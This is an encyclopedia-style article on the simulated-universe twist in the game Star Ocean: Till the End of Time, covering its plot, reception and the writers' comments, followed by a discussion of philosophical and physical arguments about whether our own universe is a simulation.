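# Star Ocean: Till the End of Time and characters who learn they are simulated

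## The game, its simulated universe and how the heroes discover it

*Star Ocean: Till the End of Time* is a Japanese action role-playing game for the PlayStation 2 and the third main entry in a science-fiction series that began in 1996. The studio tri-Ace developed it, and Yoshiharu Gotanda directed it and wrote it with Hiroshi Ogawa. The player leads a small party from planet to planet, fights battles in real time and follows a long, mostly fixed story. The party's members discover that their universe is the Eternal Sphere, an online game played by people in a higher world, and that the game's owner has decided to delete them. The rest of the plot, including the ending, is revealed below.

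Enix published the game in Japan on 27 February 2003, according to PSX Data Center's *Star Ocean* page, shortly before the company merged with Square to become Square Enix. The first version was buggy, and some early PlayStation 2 consoles could not run it. An expanded Director's Cut followed in Japan in January 2004. It raised the number of playable characters from eight to ten and added dungeons, costumes and a two-player combat mode, according to RPGClassics' *Questions And Answers*. Translators worked from the Director's Cut, so North American and European players got that version later in 2004. A PlayStation 4 version came out in 2017, according to MobyGames' *Star Ocean* page. The translation obscured the meaning of some names: the hero Fayt Leingod is Fate Linegod in Japan, and his ally Maria Traydor is Maria Traitor.

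The twist may have been inspired by Jostein Gaarder's novel *Sophie's World* (1991), in which a girl learns that she is a character in a book. Contributors to the Star Ocean Wiki, a fan-run encyclopedia of the series, name the novel as the inspiration. As evidence, they cite the similarity of the names Sophia Esteed and Albel Nox to Gaarder's Sophie Amundsen and Alberto Knox.

Much of the lore is in an in-game dictionary. The game adds an entry when a new term appears in coloured text, and some entries gain a second or third part as the plot advances. Early entries contain only what people in the story know at that point. Fans have transcribed the entries on places and political powers, both on the Star Ocean Wiki and in RPGClassics' *Political Bodies/Place Terms*. Because this text comes from the game, it is better evidence than fans' plot summaries, though the summaries cover many events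 that the dictionary leaves out.

### From a holiday to the Time Gate

The year is SD 772 in the game's calendar, or AD 2858. Earth belongs to the Pangalactic Federation, an alliance of several hundred intelligent species. Fayt is a college student on a family holiday on the resort planet Hyda IV, with his parents Robert and Ryoko and his childhood friend Sophia Esteed. His father tells him off for playing holographic combat games instead of doing his coursework in symbological genetics, the study of magic in the genes. The player therefore first meets Fayt fighting simulated opponents for fun, and the 4D beings, who inhabit the world above, turn out to be doing roughly the same with Fayt's universe.

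Then the Vendeeni attack. They are a neutral people with one planet, a small military and the most advanced science in the galaxy. They capture Robert Leingod, the Federation's most distinguished scientist, and go looking for his son, Fayt. Fayt escapes in a pod and crash-lands on an underdeveloped planet, then soon afterwards on another, Elicoor II, where he spends much of the game caught up in a war between two kingdoms. When a Vendeeni battleship appears over the battlefield, he destroys it with a power he did not know he had. Maria, who leads an anti-Federation group called Quark, then finds him and explains that she has a similar power and that Robert's research caused both. Robert dies during a hostage exchange before he can tell them why he did it.

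By this time the Executioners, monsters that attack from space, have destroyed the home world of the Aldian Empire, the only force equal to the Federation according to the dictionary. They then massacre the empire's former subjects, break one Federation station after another and devastate Earth. The party travels to Moonbase, a station in lunar orbit where Robert had his laboratory, and finds the records there.

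The records concern Styx, a planet that the Federation has closed to everyone, along with five light years of surrounding space. An ancient device called the Time Gate stands on it. In the first *Star Ocean* the heroes used the gate to travel into the past, and the dictionary describes it as a time machine with an artificial intelligence that judges who may pass. Robert's team discovered that time travel was a decoy. According to the Star Ocean Wiki, the gate leads to 4D space, and its makers added time travel to keep anyone from using the gate to get there. The team then received a warning through the gate that humanity had gone too far with symbology, the series' magic, had become a threat to "the Creator", and would be wiped out.

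The researchers kept this quiet because they expected nobody to believe them. Contributors to TV Tropes find that odd, since the researchers study magic professionally. Instead, the researchers engineered their own children, Fayt, Maria and Sophia, giving each a different power. Together, the powers were meant to let humanity defy the Creator. *Weggy's Star Ocean Series Story FAQ*, Eagleson's fan chronology based on the games' dialogue and dictionary, dates the start of the Styx research to SD 752, the births of Fayt and Maria to 753 and Sophia's birth to 755.

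The party travels to Styx on a battleship, loses the ship in an Executioner attack, and goes through the gate. It comes out in a suburban city and meets a child called Flad Garrand. In Eagleson's retelling, Flad explains that the Eternal Sphere is a simulator in which people play characters, and that the Milky Way is due for deletion because it is full of bugs.

The heroes therefore make the discovery in two stages, and the second changes the meaning of the first. At Moonbase they learn that their universe has a creator who has condemned it, and they think of this creator as a god. The dictionary's entry on 4D space identifies the 4D beings as the supposed creators and adds that nothing else is known. The heroes learn only from Flad that the god is a company, which made their galaxy as a product and is having trouble maintaining it.

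### How the Eternal Sphere works

The company is Sphere, and its president, Luther Lansfeld, is the Creator mentioned in the warning. Sphere began as a small, obscure studio under another owner, and its first title was an action game about a police chief. According to the Star Ocean Wiki, Luther then wrote the core routines for simulating a universe with more than one time axis. Irisa Pahm, Eleanor Duran and Palmira Armes were on the original team with him. The simulation was so successful that Sphere became the effective government of the Lost City, one of seven major cities in 4D space.

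According to the dictionary, most people in 4D space do not work. Sphere built an entire city, Gemity, to entertain them. Visitors there can experience the Eternal Sphere "as if you are there", which the entry compares to an amusement park. The simulation exists to give these people something to do, and nothing suggests that anybody built it for research or to learn about their own past.

The simulation's programmers left traces in the religion of Elicoor II, whose believers mistake them for gods. The Church of Apris worships a sun god, three moon goddesses and their eight divine children. According to its scriptures, the sun god and the goddesses flew into the sky from the ruins of Mosel, and the children gather there. Two of the goddesses are called Irisa and Palmira, and the children include Aire, Leiria, Shar, Solon, Oreas and Folstar. All of these names appear on the Star Ocean Wiki's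 list of Sphere staff. On the same list, Luther's sister Blair, the official in charge of the Milky Way, also runs the "Apris" Project. Annotators at RPGClassics point out that the believers are close to the truth in thinking that gods enter and leave the world at Mosel, since the ruins contain the way through to Luther's part of the system.

Time must run differently in the two worlds, but by how much is guesswork. Eagleson estimates that the Eternal Sphere was switched on 15 to 20 billion years before Christ, as its inhabitants count time. This is a fan's inference, apparently based on matching the game to real cosmology. But any date of that order means that the simulated universe has had billions of years of history while the man who wrote its core routines still runs the company.

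Symbology is central to the plot. On primitive planets people tattoo crests on their skin to cast spells, while in the Federation symbology is an academic subject. (Earlier translations called it heraldry, and on Elicoor II it is called runology.) The Vendeeni, who have the most advanced physics in the galaxy, work out what it is. According to the dictionary, symbology can "rewrite the language that describes the universe", which destroys the axioms on which the order of the world rests. A symbologist changes the rules of the simulation, whereas an ordinary inhabitant who lights a fire acts within them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Star Ocean* entry adds that the twist has a side benefit, since it may give a science-fictional reason for the magic that had always existed alongside the series' starships.

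Luther keeps his own data in a space separate from the game world. Its outer layer is the Firewall, a security zone against hackers and against viruses backed by governments in 4D space. Behind it is the Spiral Tower, which holds the data and has defences against attack from other cities. By the time the heroes reach the tower, Luther has added more programs and set them running at full speed, and the strain has made the whole space unstable. RPGClassics reasonably concludes from the entry on the Firewall that Sphere already had enemies in its own world and that Luther did not build the Firewall in a panic against Fayt.

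According to the dictionary entries, the Leingods, Sophia's father and Maria's foster mother developed the powers of Destruction (Fayt), Alteration (Maria) and Connection (Sophia) to fight back against the 4D beings. If symbology is a way of editing the universe's code, then each of these children has a permanent means of editing it in their body. Fayt's power removes things, as it did the Vendeeni battleship. Sophia's links one space to another, and according to the Star Ocean Wiki, she alone uses the gate for its real purpose. In Eagleson's account, the group combines its powers to open the way, and other summaries also say all three are needed. These accounts are compatible if Connection opens the gate and the other two powers equip the party for what waits on the far side, which would also fit the dictionary's description of the powers as a way to fight back.

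The party's crossing out of the simulation is the least computer-like event in the story. Being able to rewrite any line of the program might let a simulated person do anything inside the machine, but it would take something more to give that person a physical body outside it. The party members have such bodies when they enter Sphere's headquarters and beat the head of security.

### What provoked Luther

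In the Star Ocean Wiki's article on Sphere, Luther decides to erase the Milky Way over its inhabitants' experiments with symbology, which the article calls the universe's processing code. Summaries of the game often give a broader reason, that the universe's people became self-aware. According to the article, the researchers travel to Styx, study the Time Gate, learn that they have makers, and plan an expedition to 4D space. Luther then uses the gate to tell them that symbology is the Creator's science and that they have trespassed on it. They ask whether giving up the work would be enough, but he refuses because he thinks the galaxy has become too dangerous to keep. He has the Executioners written to erase it, closes the region to the public, and describes the purpose as stopping further "contamination" of the Eternal Sphere.

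Other accounts differ in emphasis. The Star Ocean Wiki's page on the Time Gate mentions only the excessive use of symbology. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, research into symbology angered the Creator, and symbology has to be suppressed because it lets the inhabitants break through to the people who made them. Flad attributes the problem to bugs. This may well be how a customer would hear of the same event, since Sphere would regard a character who rewrites the code from within as a malfunction. Self-awareness is not the offence in any of these accounts. Blair instead gives it as a reason to spare the inhabitants, arguing that they are as sentient as 4D beings.

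The history of the series supports the narrow reading, and perhaps an even narrower one. Thinking people had lived in the Eternal Sphere for ages without any reaction from Luther. So had people who used symbology, and some had used it on a terrifying scale. Eagleson's chronology includes the Nedians, who billions of years earlier bred superhumans by much the same genetic method as Robert Leingod, and whose creations came close to collapsing the universe in *Star Ocean: The Second Story*. No Executioners came for them. What was new about the team on Styx was that it had found the door and meant to walk through it. (It is also possible that nobody at tri-Ace had thought of Luther when they wrote the earlier games, in which case the Nedians prove very little.)

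The difference matters for judging Luther. If self-awareness were the crime, everyone on every planet would be guilty. According to the lore, a handful of scientists did something that threatened the people outside the simulation, and Luther condemned a whole galaxy for it. His motive is closer to security than to a god's jealousy of thinking creatures.

### The Vendeeni's reasoning

The Vendeeni, a people inside the simulation, saw this coming. The third part of the dictionary's entry on Vendeen, on the Star Ocean Wiki, explains why their weak and neutral planet would attack the Federation. They had worked out that 4D beings made the universe, and they feared those beings more than they feared either of the great powers. They assumed that the Creator destroys civilisations that go too far, but their response depended on how it chose its targets. If it struck only offenders, the Vendeeni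 could survive by keeping out of its sight, which they thought difficult but possible. Hiding would be useless if it became angry and destroyed everyone, so the only protection against that was to prevent its anger by halting the progress of civilisation itself.

This is why they regarded Robert's work as unforgivable. In their view, the Federation had already gone too far with symbology to turn back, and now it was preparing to rebel, which could extend the punishment from some people to everyone. On this reading, the attackers of Hyda IV are simulated people trying to police another group of simulated people before the operator notices. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives a simpler motive, that the attackers want to capture Fayt and hand him over to placate the Creator. Both could be true, but the dictionary's explanation is about stopping research and does not mention a sacrifice.

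The Vendeeni's argument is sound given their assumptions, but it fails because of facts they seem not to have had. Luther's order covered the whole Milky Way, including the Vendeeni home world in what the dictionary calls the Gamma Sector, so hiding would not have helped them. Stopping the research probably would not have helped either, because Robert's colleagues had already offered to stop and Luther had refused. Luther had condemned the galaxy before the children were engineered, and by the time the Vendeeni moved against Hyda IV, no change in behaviour could have saved them.

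### From one galaxy to everything

Up to this point Luther wants to remove one galaxy and keep the rest of his game, but the heroes make that impossible. Blair gives them an Uninstaller, a program that deletes the Executioners but works only from inside the Eternal Sphere. The party defeats two of Luther's managers who try to stop them, returns home and runs the program. The Executioners vanish, but stronger programs called Convictors replace them at once and are soon all over Elicoor II.

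Blair then suggests negotiating with Luther in person. In Eagleson's outline, the party needs the Orb of Apris, a holy relic of the church on Elicoor II, to reach him. The party retrieves the orb, enters through the ruins at Mosel, fights past the Firewall and climbs the Spiral Tower. Luther refuses to call off the deletion and, furious that he cannot contain the problem, decides to erase the entire Eternal Sphere.

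The Creator's thinking changes between the two orders. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction misses this by having him condemn reality itself from the start. The first order is a ruthless quarantine, but a company president could defend its purpose to his customers. It is meant to protect the remaining galaxies and the people of 4D space from characters who can rewrite the code. The second order destroys those galaxies, countless inhabitants who had never heard of Styx, and the product that made Sphere what it is. He carries it out, but the people he means to erase survive.

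## How the deletion ends and why players dispute the twist

The party defeats Luther at the top of the Spiral Tower, but the deletion goes ahead. In Eagleson's account, Luther deletes the Eternal Sphere but cannot delete the individual characters' data. The characters still perceive their universe as before, so nothing has changed for them. Fayt puts more weight on their sentience and decides that it means nobody can destroy their world. The will of its inhabitants then undoes the damage and makes the universe independent of 4D space.

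In the long epilogue that follows, Fayt talks to his companions about their plans and leaves alone or with one of them, depending on hidden affection scores. The other characters' endings are fixed. Cliff, a member of Quark who joined Fayt early on, leaves to negotiate the formation of a new Federation, and Peppita, a young performer, stars in her own act. The characters spend little time asking how their universe can survive being deleted, and players have had to work that out themselves.

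### How the universe could have survived

The writers seem to want players to accept Fayt's explanation, which agrees with Blair's argument for sparing the inhabitants. However, it lacks a mechanism. Minds in a program are a good reason not to delete it, but it is hard to see how they would stop the deletion from working.

Eagleson's account supplies part of a mechanism. If a universe consists of what its inhabitants perceive, and the inhabitants survive, then the universe survives with them. The trouble is that they would have to go on supplying one another with an entire universe, including the parts that none of them has visited. One ending takes place in just such a part. Albel, a swordsman from Elicoor II, goes into a dungeon under a castle and meets Romero, the King of the Dead, who has killed the rest of the expedition. (Romero presumably knows what his own dungeon looks like, so this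 does not settle the matter.)

The claim that the universe is independent of 4D space is harder to defend. If Luther could not delete the characters' data, it must still be stored somewhere, most likely on Sphere's machines. The company may have lost control of the universe, but it could presumably still cut the power. People from 4D space may also still be inside. In another ending, Nel, an agent of the kingdom of Aquaria, passes the weapons researcher Elena Frahm, who hints that she is a 4D being. Unless Elena is stranded, the two worlds are still in contact.

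A more ordinary possibility is that somebody restored a backup. According to TV Tropes contributors, Akira Kanda's manga adaptation uses this explanation, which means 4D space would still be powering the universe, just without Luther in charge. Fans had already used the same idea to explain the time travel in the first *Star Ocean*. Eagleson asks whether the Time Gate restored an old state of the Eternal Sphere and then recalculated the present from it, and quotes a reader who compares this to an operating system rebooting from a restore point.

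The endings narrow down when the backup could have been made. If the copy came from before the Executioners' attack, Cliff would not need to negotiate a new Federation, and the passengers Sophia meets on a transport ship would have no war to talk about. So somebody must have copied the universe after most of the damage, perhaps only moments before Luther's order took effect. Blair is the obvious candidate, though this is a guess. TV Tropes contributors suspect that the manga uses a backup to avoid the implication that Luther erased everyone. A backup does not really avoid that implication, because if Luther's deletion worked and somebody then loaded a copy, the people in the epilogue may not be the people who climbed the tower.

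Ethan Gach raised two stranger possibilities in Kotaku's *The Plot Twist In Star Ocean* in 2017. One is that Luther did erase the characters, and the epilogue shows only echoes of their consciousness. This fits badly with the epilogue, where the supposed echoes take up new work, make plans and run into strangers. It also contradicts Eagleson's account, in which the characters' data is what Luther fails to delete.

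Gach also suggests that 4D space is itself a simulation that somebody else made. This would make the party's physical bodies there easier to explain, since moving a character from one program to another is easier than turning data into flesh. But nothing in the ending supports this idea, and it explains how the Eternal Sphere survived only if the people one level above 4D space intervened.

The writers clearly meant sentience to matter, but the simplest explanation for the universe's survival is a late backup or data that Luther could not reach. Both could be true if someone in 4D space saved the inhabitants because they were sentient. That would be less of a triumph than Fayt believes, because the universe would still depend on the goodwill of the people who run it.

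### Reviews and sales

Critics liked the game. The Japanese magazine *Famitsu* gave it 32 out of 40, and the PlayStation 2 version has 80 out of 100 on Metacritic, a site that averages review scores. IGN gave it 9 out of 10 and GameSpot 7.9.

The usual figure for worldwide sales, about 1.37 million copies, is too low because it excludes Europe, Australia and the PlayStation 4 version. It is the sum of 533,373 copies of the original version in Japan, 207,881 copies of the Director's Cut there and an estimated 630,000 copies in the United States by July 2006.

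The early complaints in Japan were about bugs. RPGFan's January 2006 review mentions "great disappointment" at the Japanese release and then immediately discusses the glitches. Enix blamed Sony for the consoles that could not run the game, and Sony denied responsibility.

Reviews reveal little about how people first reacted to the twist, since explaining it would have spoiled the game. Stephen Harris's RPGFan review, from September 2004, scores the story at 94 out of 100 and praises its "plot twists and revelations", but never mentions that the universe is simulated. Its plot summary covers Fayt's escape from Hyda IV in detail, then only hints at terrifying secrets in his father's research. Still, Harris's score suggests that the twist did not ruin the story for everyone at the time.

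### The case against the twist

When Square Enix announced *Star Ocean: The Divine Force*, the blogger ZombiePie wrote an angry, detailed attack on the games site Giant Bomb, titled *There's A New Star Ocean And tri-Ace Refuses To Own Up*. ZombiePie calls *Till the End of Time* fun for about 80 per cent of its length and its ending stupid, and especially scorns the epilogue as roughly two hours of lectures on human consciousness. ZombiePie's main complaint is that tri-Ace threw away decades of worldbuilding for shock value, then made more games without either retracting the twist or building on it. On this view, players have little reason to care about any of the characters if everyone exists in somebody's online game and the makers won't say what follows from that.

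"Decades" is an exaggeration, since the first game was less than seven years old when the third came out. tri-Ace probably didn't throw the earlier games away, either. The producer, Yoshinori Yamagishi, described the third game as the studio's "ultimate vision" of the whole *Star Ocean* world, and its dictionary contains what look like attempts to tie the older plots to the new premise. Eagleson quotes the entry on Berial, one of Luther's managers, who sometimes interferes in the Eternal Sphere to keep it from stagnating. He has created very powerful characters, switched some people's homelands and removed bugs from "a certain time control loop program". That program sounds like the Time Gate. A fan called K_19 suspects that Berial also released the Ten Wise Men, the villains of *The Second Story*, from the prison that had held them for billions of years.

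A player who loved the earlier games might find this worse than being ignored, because it suggests that an employee in another world arranged some of the series' great disasters to keep his customers interested.

ZombiePie claims that the earlier heroes were "just avatars", meaning figures that 4D beings controlled from outside. Some inhabitants of the Eternal Sphere probably do have a player behind them, and Elena may be one, since Flad describes it as a place where people take the role of a character. But TV Tropes contributors describe the main characters as NPCs, or non-player characters, which a game runs by itself, and the plot supports them. Fayt and his friends walk out of the simulation and go on thinking, arguing and fighting in a world where no player could be steering them. Gach recalls that when they arrive, one bystander screams, another reports that something has come out of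 the Eternal Sphere display, and a third asks whether it is a new feature. People who were used to steering these characters would hardly be so surprised to see them act alone.

It would be odd if the heroes of the first two games had players, though none of this rules it out. Blair argues for sparing the galaxy because its inhabitants have minds of their own, and Luther dismisses them as mere data. Neither position would make much sense if paying customers controlled the characters. Berial changes people's circumstances and leaves them to react, which also suggests that the world mostly runs itself. ZombiePie could more plausibly complain that the earlier heroes' adventures may have been rigged.

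The title of one part of the post claims that the twist almost killed the series, but the figures don't support this. By 2013 the series had shipped just over 4.2 million copies, and the third game accounts for about a third of that even on the incomplete count. Three more main games followed. Their reviews were weaker, with Metacritic scores of 72 to 74 for *The Last Hope*, 58 for *Integrity and Faithlessness* and 68 to 70 for *The Divine Force*, but reviewers could have disliked those games for reasons unrelated to the twist.

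### The case for it

Gach, too, disliked the twist at first. It seemed to come from nowhere and felt like a "massive cop-out", and the characters' melodramatic response made it worse. Gach returned to the game nearly thirteen years later, when it came out on PlayStation 4, and found the twist much easier to take seriously. By then Elon Musk was saying in public that we probably live in a simulation, and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had made a similar argument at a panel discussion. Virtual worlds had become more convincing, and it was easier to imagine a civilisation making one that its inhabitants could not tell from reality.

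Gach also defends the story's open ending. René Descartes imagined a demon that deceived him about everything and concluded that he could at least be sure he existed, because he was thinking. Gach sees a similar idea in the ending. If the characters cannot tell whether they are in an illusion, it may not matter much whether they are, and they get on with their lives. Gach still calls the climax one of the most confusing in any video game.

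This defends the premise better than it defends the plot. The twist was no better prepared in 2017 than in 2003, and a reader could accept everything Gach writes about simulations and still agree with ZombiePie about the sequels. Other defenders say more about the earlier games. In the fan guide *The Star Ocean Universe*, Lees describes an "under story" that runs through the series and becomes apparent only in the third game. On that view, the twist explains the older material, including its magic, and does not cancel it. ZombiePie also mentions fans who enjoy the twist because the game's characters end up in the players' world. They see this as a reversal of *isekai*, a Japanese genre in which a person from our world ends up in a fantasy world or a game.

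### The makers' reply and the later games

In the 2016 interview *Is Star Ocean*, Siliconera asked Hiroshi Ogawa, who wrote the game with Gotanda, why later games had not continued from the revelation that the characters live in a simulation. Ogawa replied that Gotanda had discussed this in a Japanese interview for the series' twentieth anniversary and thought that fans had misinterpreted the story. Gotanda does not deny that the game's world is a simulation. According to Ogawa, Gotanda thinks that our own world is probably one too, and that if God may create a world like ours, humans may create a simulated one.

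Ogawa did not say what the misinterpretation was. It was most likely the idea that a simulated universe is fake, so that the twist makes everything in the series unreal. If Gotanda thinks that we are probably simulated ourselves, he can hardly have meant the discovery to show that Fayt's life is worthless. This is a fair answer to why players should care about the characters, but it is second-hand, and players in 2003 had only the game to judge by.

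ZombiePie is right about the direction the series took afterwards. Every later main game takes place before the events of the third.

| Game | First release | Year of the story |
|---|---|---|
| *Star Ocean* | 1996 | SD 346 |
| *The Second Story* | 1998 | SD 366 |
| *Blue Sphere* | 2001 | SD 368 |
| *Till the End of Time* | 2003 | SD 772 |
| *The Last Hope* | 2009 | SD 10 |
| *Integrity and Faithlessness* | 2016 | SD 537 |
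| *The Divine Force* | 2022 | SD 583 |

Ogawa gives a commercial explanation. Seven years had passed since *The Last Hope*, tri-Ace wanted new players, and a story set after the third game would have confused them, so Gotanda chose the earlier period. This motive is plausible but incomplete. Players of the third game in 2003 also had to learn what 4D space was, and the writers explained it through a conversation between the heroes and a child. A sequel, however, would have to reveal the twist at the start, which would spoil the third game for anyone who went back to it.

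ZombiePie remembers tri-Ace giving a blunter answer when it visited the website 1Up to show *The Last Hope*. Pressed about the third game's ending, the studio eventually replied that all the stories deserved respect but "each game is its own story". Fans still connect the games. Eagleson suggests that the Eternal Sphere runs on several servers, and that the hero of *The Last Hope* crosses from one to another when he visits a parallel Earth in 1957. Some players think *Integrity and Faithlessness* alludes to the twist because it plays like an online game, but ZombiePie is impatient with such hints and wants the makers to address the twist openly.

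Ogawa told Siliconera that Gotanda had thought up a story set after the third game, but that it was all in Gotanda's mind and the staff did not know it. Shuichi Kobayashi, a producer at Square Enix, had asked Gotanda about plans for the next game and heard about something else.

The series turned thirty on 19 July 2026. In *Star Ocean, trent'anni di un JRPG di nicchia*, an Italian retrospective, Colli (2026) describes it as loved but unlucky, both a pioneer and a prisoner of its past. Colli is judging the whole series, but the twist is a large part of its reputation. TV Tropes calls the third game "(in)famous" for it and lists it among the surprises that people know about without having played the game. The anniversary did not bring Gotanda's continuation. Lada (2026) reported in *No New Game Will Appear at Star Ocean 30th Anniversary Live Stream* that Square Enix had no new game to show.

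## What simulation arguments say about such a universe

The best-known argument about living in a simulation dates from 2003, the year the game came out in Japan. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three claims is true:

- Almost no civilisations at our level ever become able to simulate conscious people.
- Almost none of the civilisations that become able to do it run many simulations of their own past.
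- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation, so we almost certainly do too.

Bostrom calls a simulation of its makers' own past an ancestor simulation. His argument assumes that minds can run on computers, which philosophers call substrate-independence. He assumes a fairly weak version, in which a program that copies the brain's computations in enough detail, perhaps synapse by synapse, would have experiences, but one that merely behaves like a person might not be conscious.

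An advanced civilisation would probably have enough computing power to run such a simulation. Bostrom estimates that simulating every human mind in history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so even the higher figure would use only a millionth of its capacity for one second.

The rest is counting. Let p be the share of civilisations that reach the needed technology, q the share of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. Suppose that an average of H people live in a civilisation before it reaches the technology. A simulation of that history also contains about H people, so for every H unsimulated people there are pqNH simulated ones. H cancels out, and the simulated fraction of all human-like observers is:

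f = pqN / (pqN + 1)

If p = 0.1, q = 0.1 and N = 1,000, then pqN is 10. There are ten simulated people for every unsimulated one, and f is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If each interested civilisation runs a million simulations instead, f rises to 99.99 per cent. It would then fall to 1 per cent only if p times q were about one in a hundred million. This is why Bostrom thinks that p is close to zero, q is close to zero, or f is close to one.

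If 91 per cent of people carry a gene that has no noticeable effect, and you have never been tested for it, you should be 91 per cent confident that you carry it. Bostrom argues in the same way that if we can't tell from our experience whether we are simulated, our confidence that we are should equal f.

Nobody knows p, q or N, so we can't conclude that we are 91 per cent likely to live in a simulation. Bostrom suggested dividing our confidence roughly evenly among the three claims. More recently, in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he gave the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declined to name a figure.

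### Kipping's reply

People who put the odds that we are simulated at a billion to one, as Elon Musk has, assume that somebody runs these simulations. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, the astronomer Kipping (2020) includes the possibility that nobody does. Kipping merges Bostrom's first two claims into one hypothesis, that no civilisation simulates conscious people, and compares it with the hypothesis that some civilisation does. Because there is no evidence for either, Kipping gives each a starting probability of one half.

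If nobody runs simulations, we are not in one. If somebody does, and there are n simulated worlds and one original, our chance of being in a simulated world is n/(n + 1). If these two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is half of that. With ten simulated worlds, it is about 45 per cent, and with more, it approaches 50 per cent without reaching it.

This is a good answer to Musk but a weak one to Bostrom, whose even split gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of only about a third. Kipping's limit of 50 per cent also depends on the choice of starting odds, and he notes that one could give the simulation hypothesis a lower starting probability because it is more complicated. The calculation does show that a huge number of *possible* simulations is no evidence that anybody has made one. If we began running such simulations ourselves, that doubt would disappear, and Kipping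 finds that we would then almost certainly be in a simulation.

### Where the game fits the argument

Fayt's party doesn't need a statistical argument to conclude that it is simulated, because it has direct evidence. Bostrom gives two examples of observations that would settle the question: a message window that appears and announces the simulation, or the makers bringing you into their own level of reality. The party experiences something close to the second, though it enters the makers' world by its own efforts.

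Bostrom is sceptical when people in our world report glitches, since hallucination, faulty memory and fraud are likelier explanations. Those explanations would be implausible for Fayt, because several people share the experience and bring home a program that works. They might still wonder whether 4D space is itself an illusion, but the philosopher Preston Greene points out in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that evidence of this kind supports the simulation hypothesis whether or not it is genuine. The party's home is a simulation if they really visited a higher world, and they are in a simulation anyway if a program faked the visit.

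Bostrom's formula also does not cover the Eternal Sphere, which was made as entertainment and not to re-create its makers' past. A Federation philosopher who had never heard of Styx could have used Bostrom's argument to suspect, correctly, that the Federation was simulated, but would have mistakenly expected the makers to be the Federation's own descendants.

Bostrom accepts that simulators might create people and worlds very unlike their own. His original paper concentrates on ancestor simulations because it is less clear that we can treat ourselves as a random pick from a group of very different observers. Greene thinks the argument gives us no reason to believe in other kinds of simulation.

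H cancels out of the formula only because an ancestor simulation has about as many people as the history it copies. The Eternal Sphere has many galaxies and billions of years of history, so simulated people could far outnumber everyone who has ever lived in 4D space, even if the company ran only this one universe.

Katsamakas (2023) argues in *Business models for the simulation hypothesis* that even a very advanced civilisation would want a business reason for simulating a universe. The simulation might be an internal project, a service for paying clients, or a platform on which outsiders build and sell their own additions. Each could provide entertainment, among other purposes. The Eternal Sphere is most like the service, which Katsamakas imagines clients buying for a one-off fee, a subscription or both.

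In his original paper, Bostrom suggests a reason to doubt that there would be a market for such games, which is that advanced beings might find them an inefficient source of pleasure if they could stimulate the brain's reward centres directly. The people of 4D space evidently still enjoy games, since they have a city of amusements.

Katsamakas also suggests that running an internal project for fifteen billion years would be a poor use of time, which might count against the simulation hypothesis. But simulating fifteen billion years of history needn't take fifteen billion years. Kipping notes that the makers could speed the simulation up, slow it down or pause it. Sphere must have sped up the Eternal Sphere enormously.

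The business perspective is most useful about risk. Katsamakas lists software bugs, hackers, inhabitants who try to escape, and an operator who becomes dissatisfied and ends the simulation, all of which Sphere has to deal with. A commercial motive gives the makers a reason to keep a universe running only while it is worth more to them than the trouble it causes.

### Whether any computer could run it

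The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, tries to rule out the simulation hypothesis by calculating how much energy a simulation would need. The calculation relies on the ideas that a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, and that erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which is smaller in a colder computer. Vazza assumes a computer as cold as the background radiation in space, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

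| What the computer simulates | Information (bits) | Minimum energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| The visible universe in full detail | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Earth in full detail | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | about 3 × 10⁵² |
| Earth in low detail | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ |

Simulating the universe in full would take more than 10³⁰ times the energy in the visible universe. Just setting up the detailed Earth would mean converting the mass of a star cluster into energy. The low-detail Earth would take much less energy, roughly what the Sun gives off in two minutes. Neutrinos, particles that can pass through the planet, determine its level of detail. Physicists have detected some with so much energy that a grid coarser than about 10⁻²¹ centimetres could not reproduce them. However, in the published version of the paper, Vazza calculates that even a black hole used as a computer would take geological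 ages to simulate one second of this low-detail Earth.

Bostrom replies that Vazza estimated the resources needed for the wrong kind of simulation. A simulation only has to look right to the people inside it, so it can leave out whatever nobody is examining and fill in the details when somebody looks. It would not have to track neutrinos through the Earth if it could produce a convincing reading at the detector. Edge and Brown (2026) make a similar case in a commentary with the same title as Vazza's paper. In their accompanying post, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they compare this to a video game, which draws a wall without simulating its molecules.

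Vazza had partly anticipated this. If many people share a world and do experiments in it, their results have to agree, and he thinks that keeping them consistent would soon require a detailed model of the planet. Edge and Brown reply that he asserts this without showing it. Their criticism is fair, but their own position also has a gap. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) summarises an objection from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who asks what algorithm could recognise that a conscious being is about to look at something and fill in the details without ever creating a contradiction. Small-scale events also affect large-scale ones, as in the weather, so a program can't ignore them. Bostrom answers that a superintelligence could do this, and could edit people's memories or return to a saved point if it made a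 mistake. This is possible, but it relies on assumptions about a superintelligence's abilities instead of an energy estimate.

Luther is a much less capable engineer than the ones Bostrom has in mind. When the researchers on Styx discover their makers, he doesn't edit their memories or rewind the simulation. Leaving out details that nobody observes would also save him less computation than it would save someone simulating Earth, because hundreds of intelligent species are travelling around the Milky Way and observing it.

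Vazza's figures don't show that the Eternal Sphere is impossible, though, because they apply to a computer in a universe like ours. When he varied the constants of physics at random, he found combinations that would allow a low-detail Earth, all of them very different from our own. He considers universes with entirely different laws or numbers of dimensions beyond testing. Conscious creatures in *Pac-Man*, he writes, could not work out that our world has gravity or a third dimension. 4D space, as the name suggests, is supposed to have more dimensions than the heroes' universe. (It also has suburbs, and the party can walk around in them, so the difference can't be as drastic as it sounds.)

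### The danger of finding out

Physicists have suggested ways to test whether we live in a simulation. One is to look for signs of an underlying grid in the directions from which the most energetic cosmic rays arrive. Greene argues that we should not run such tests, because a successful one might get our simulation shut down.

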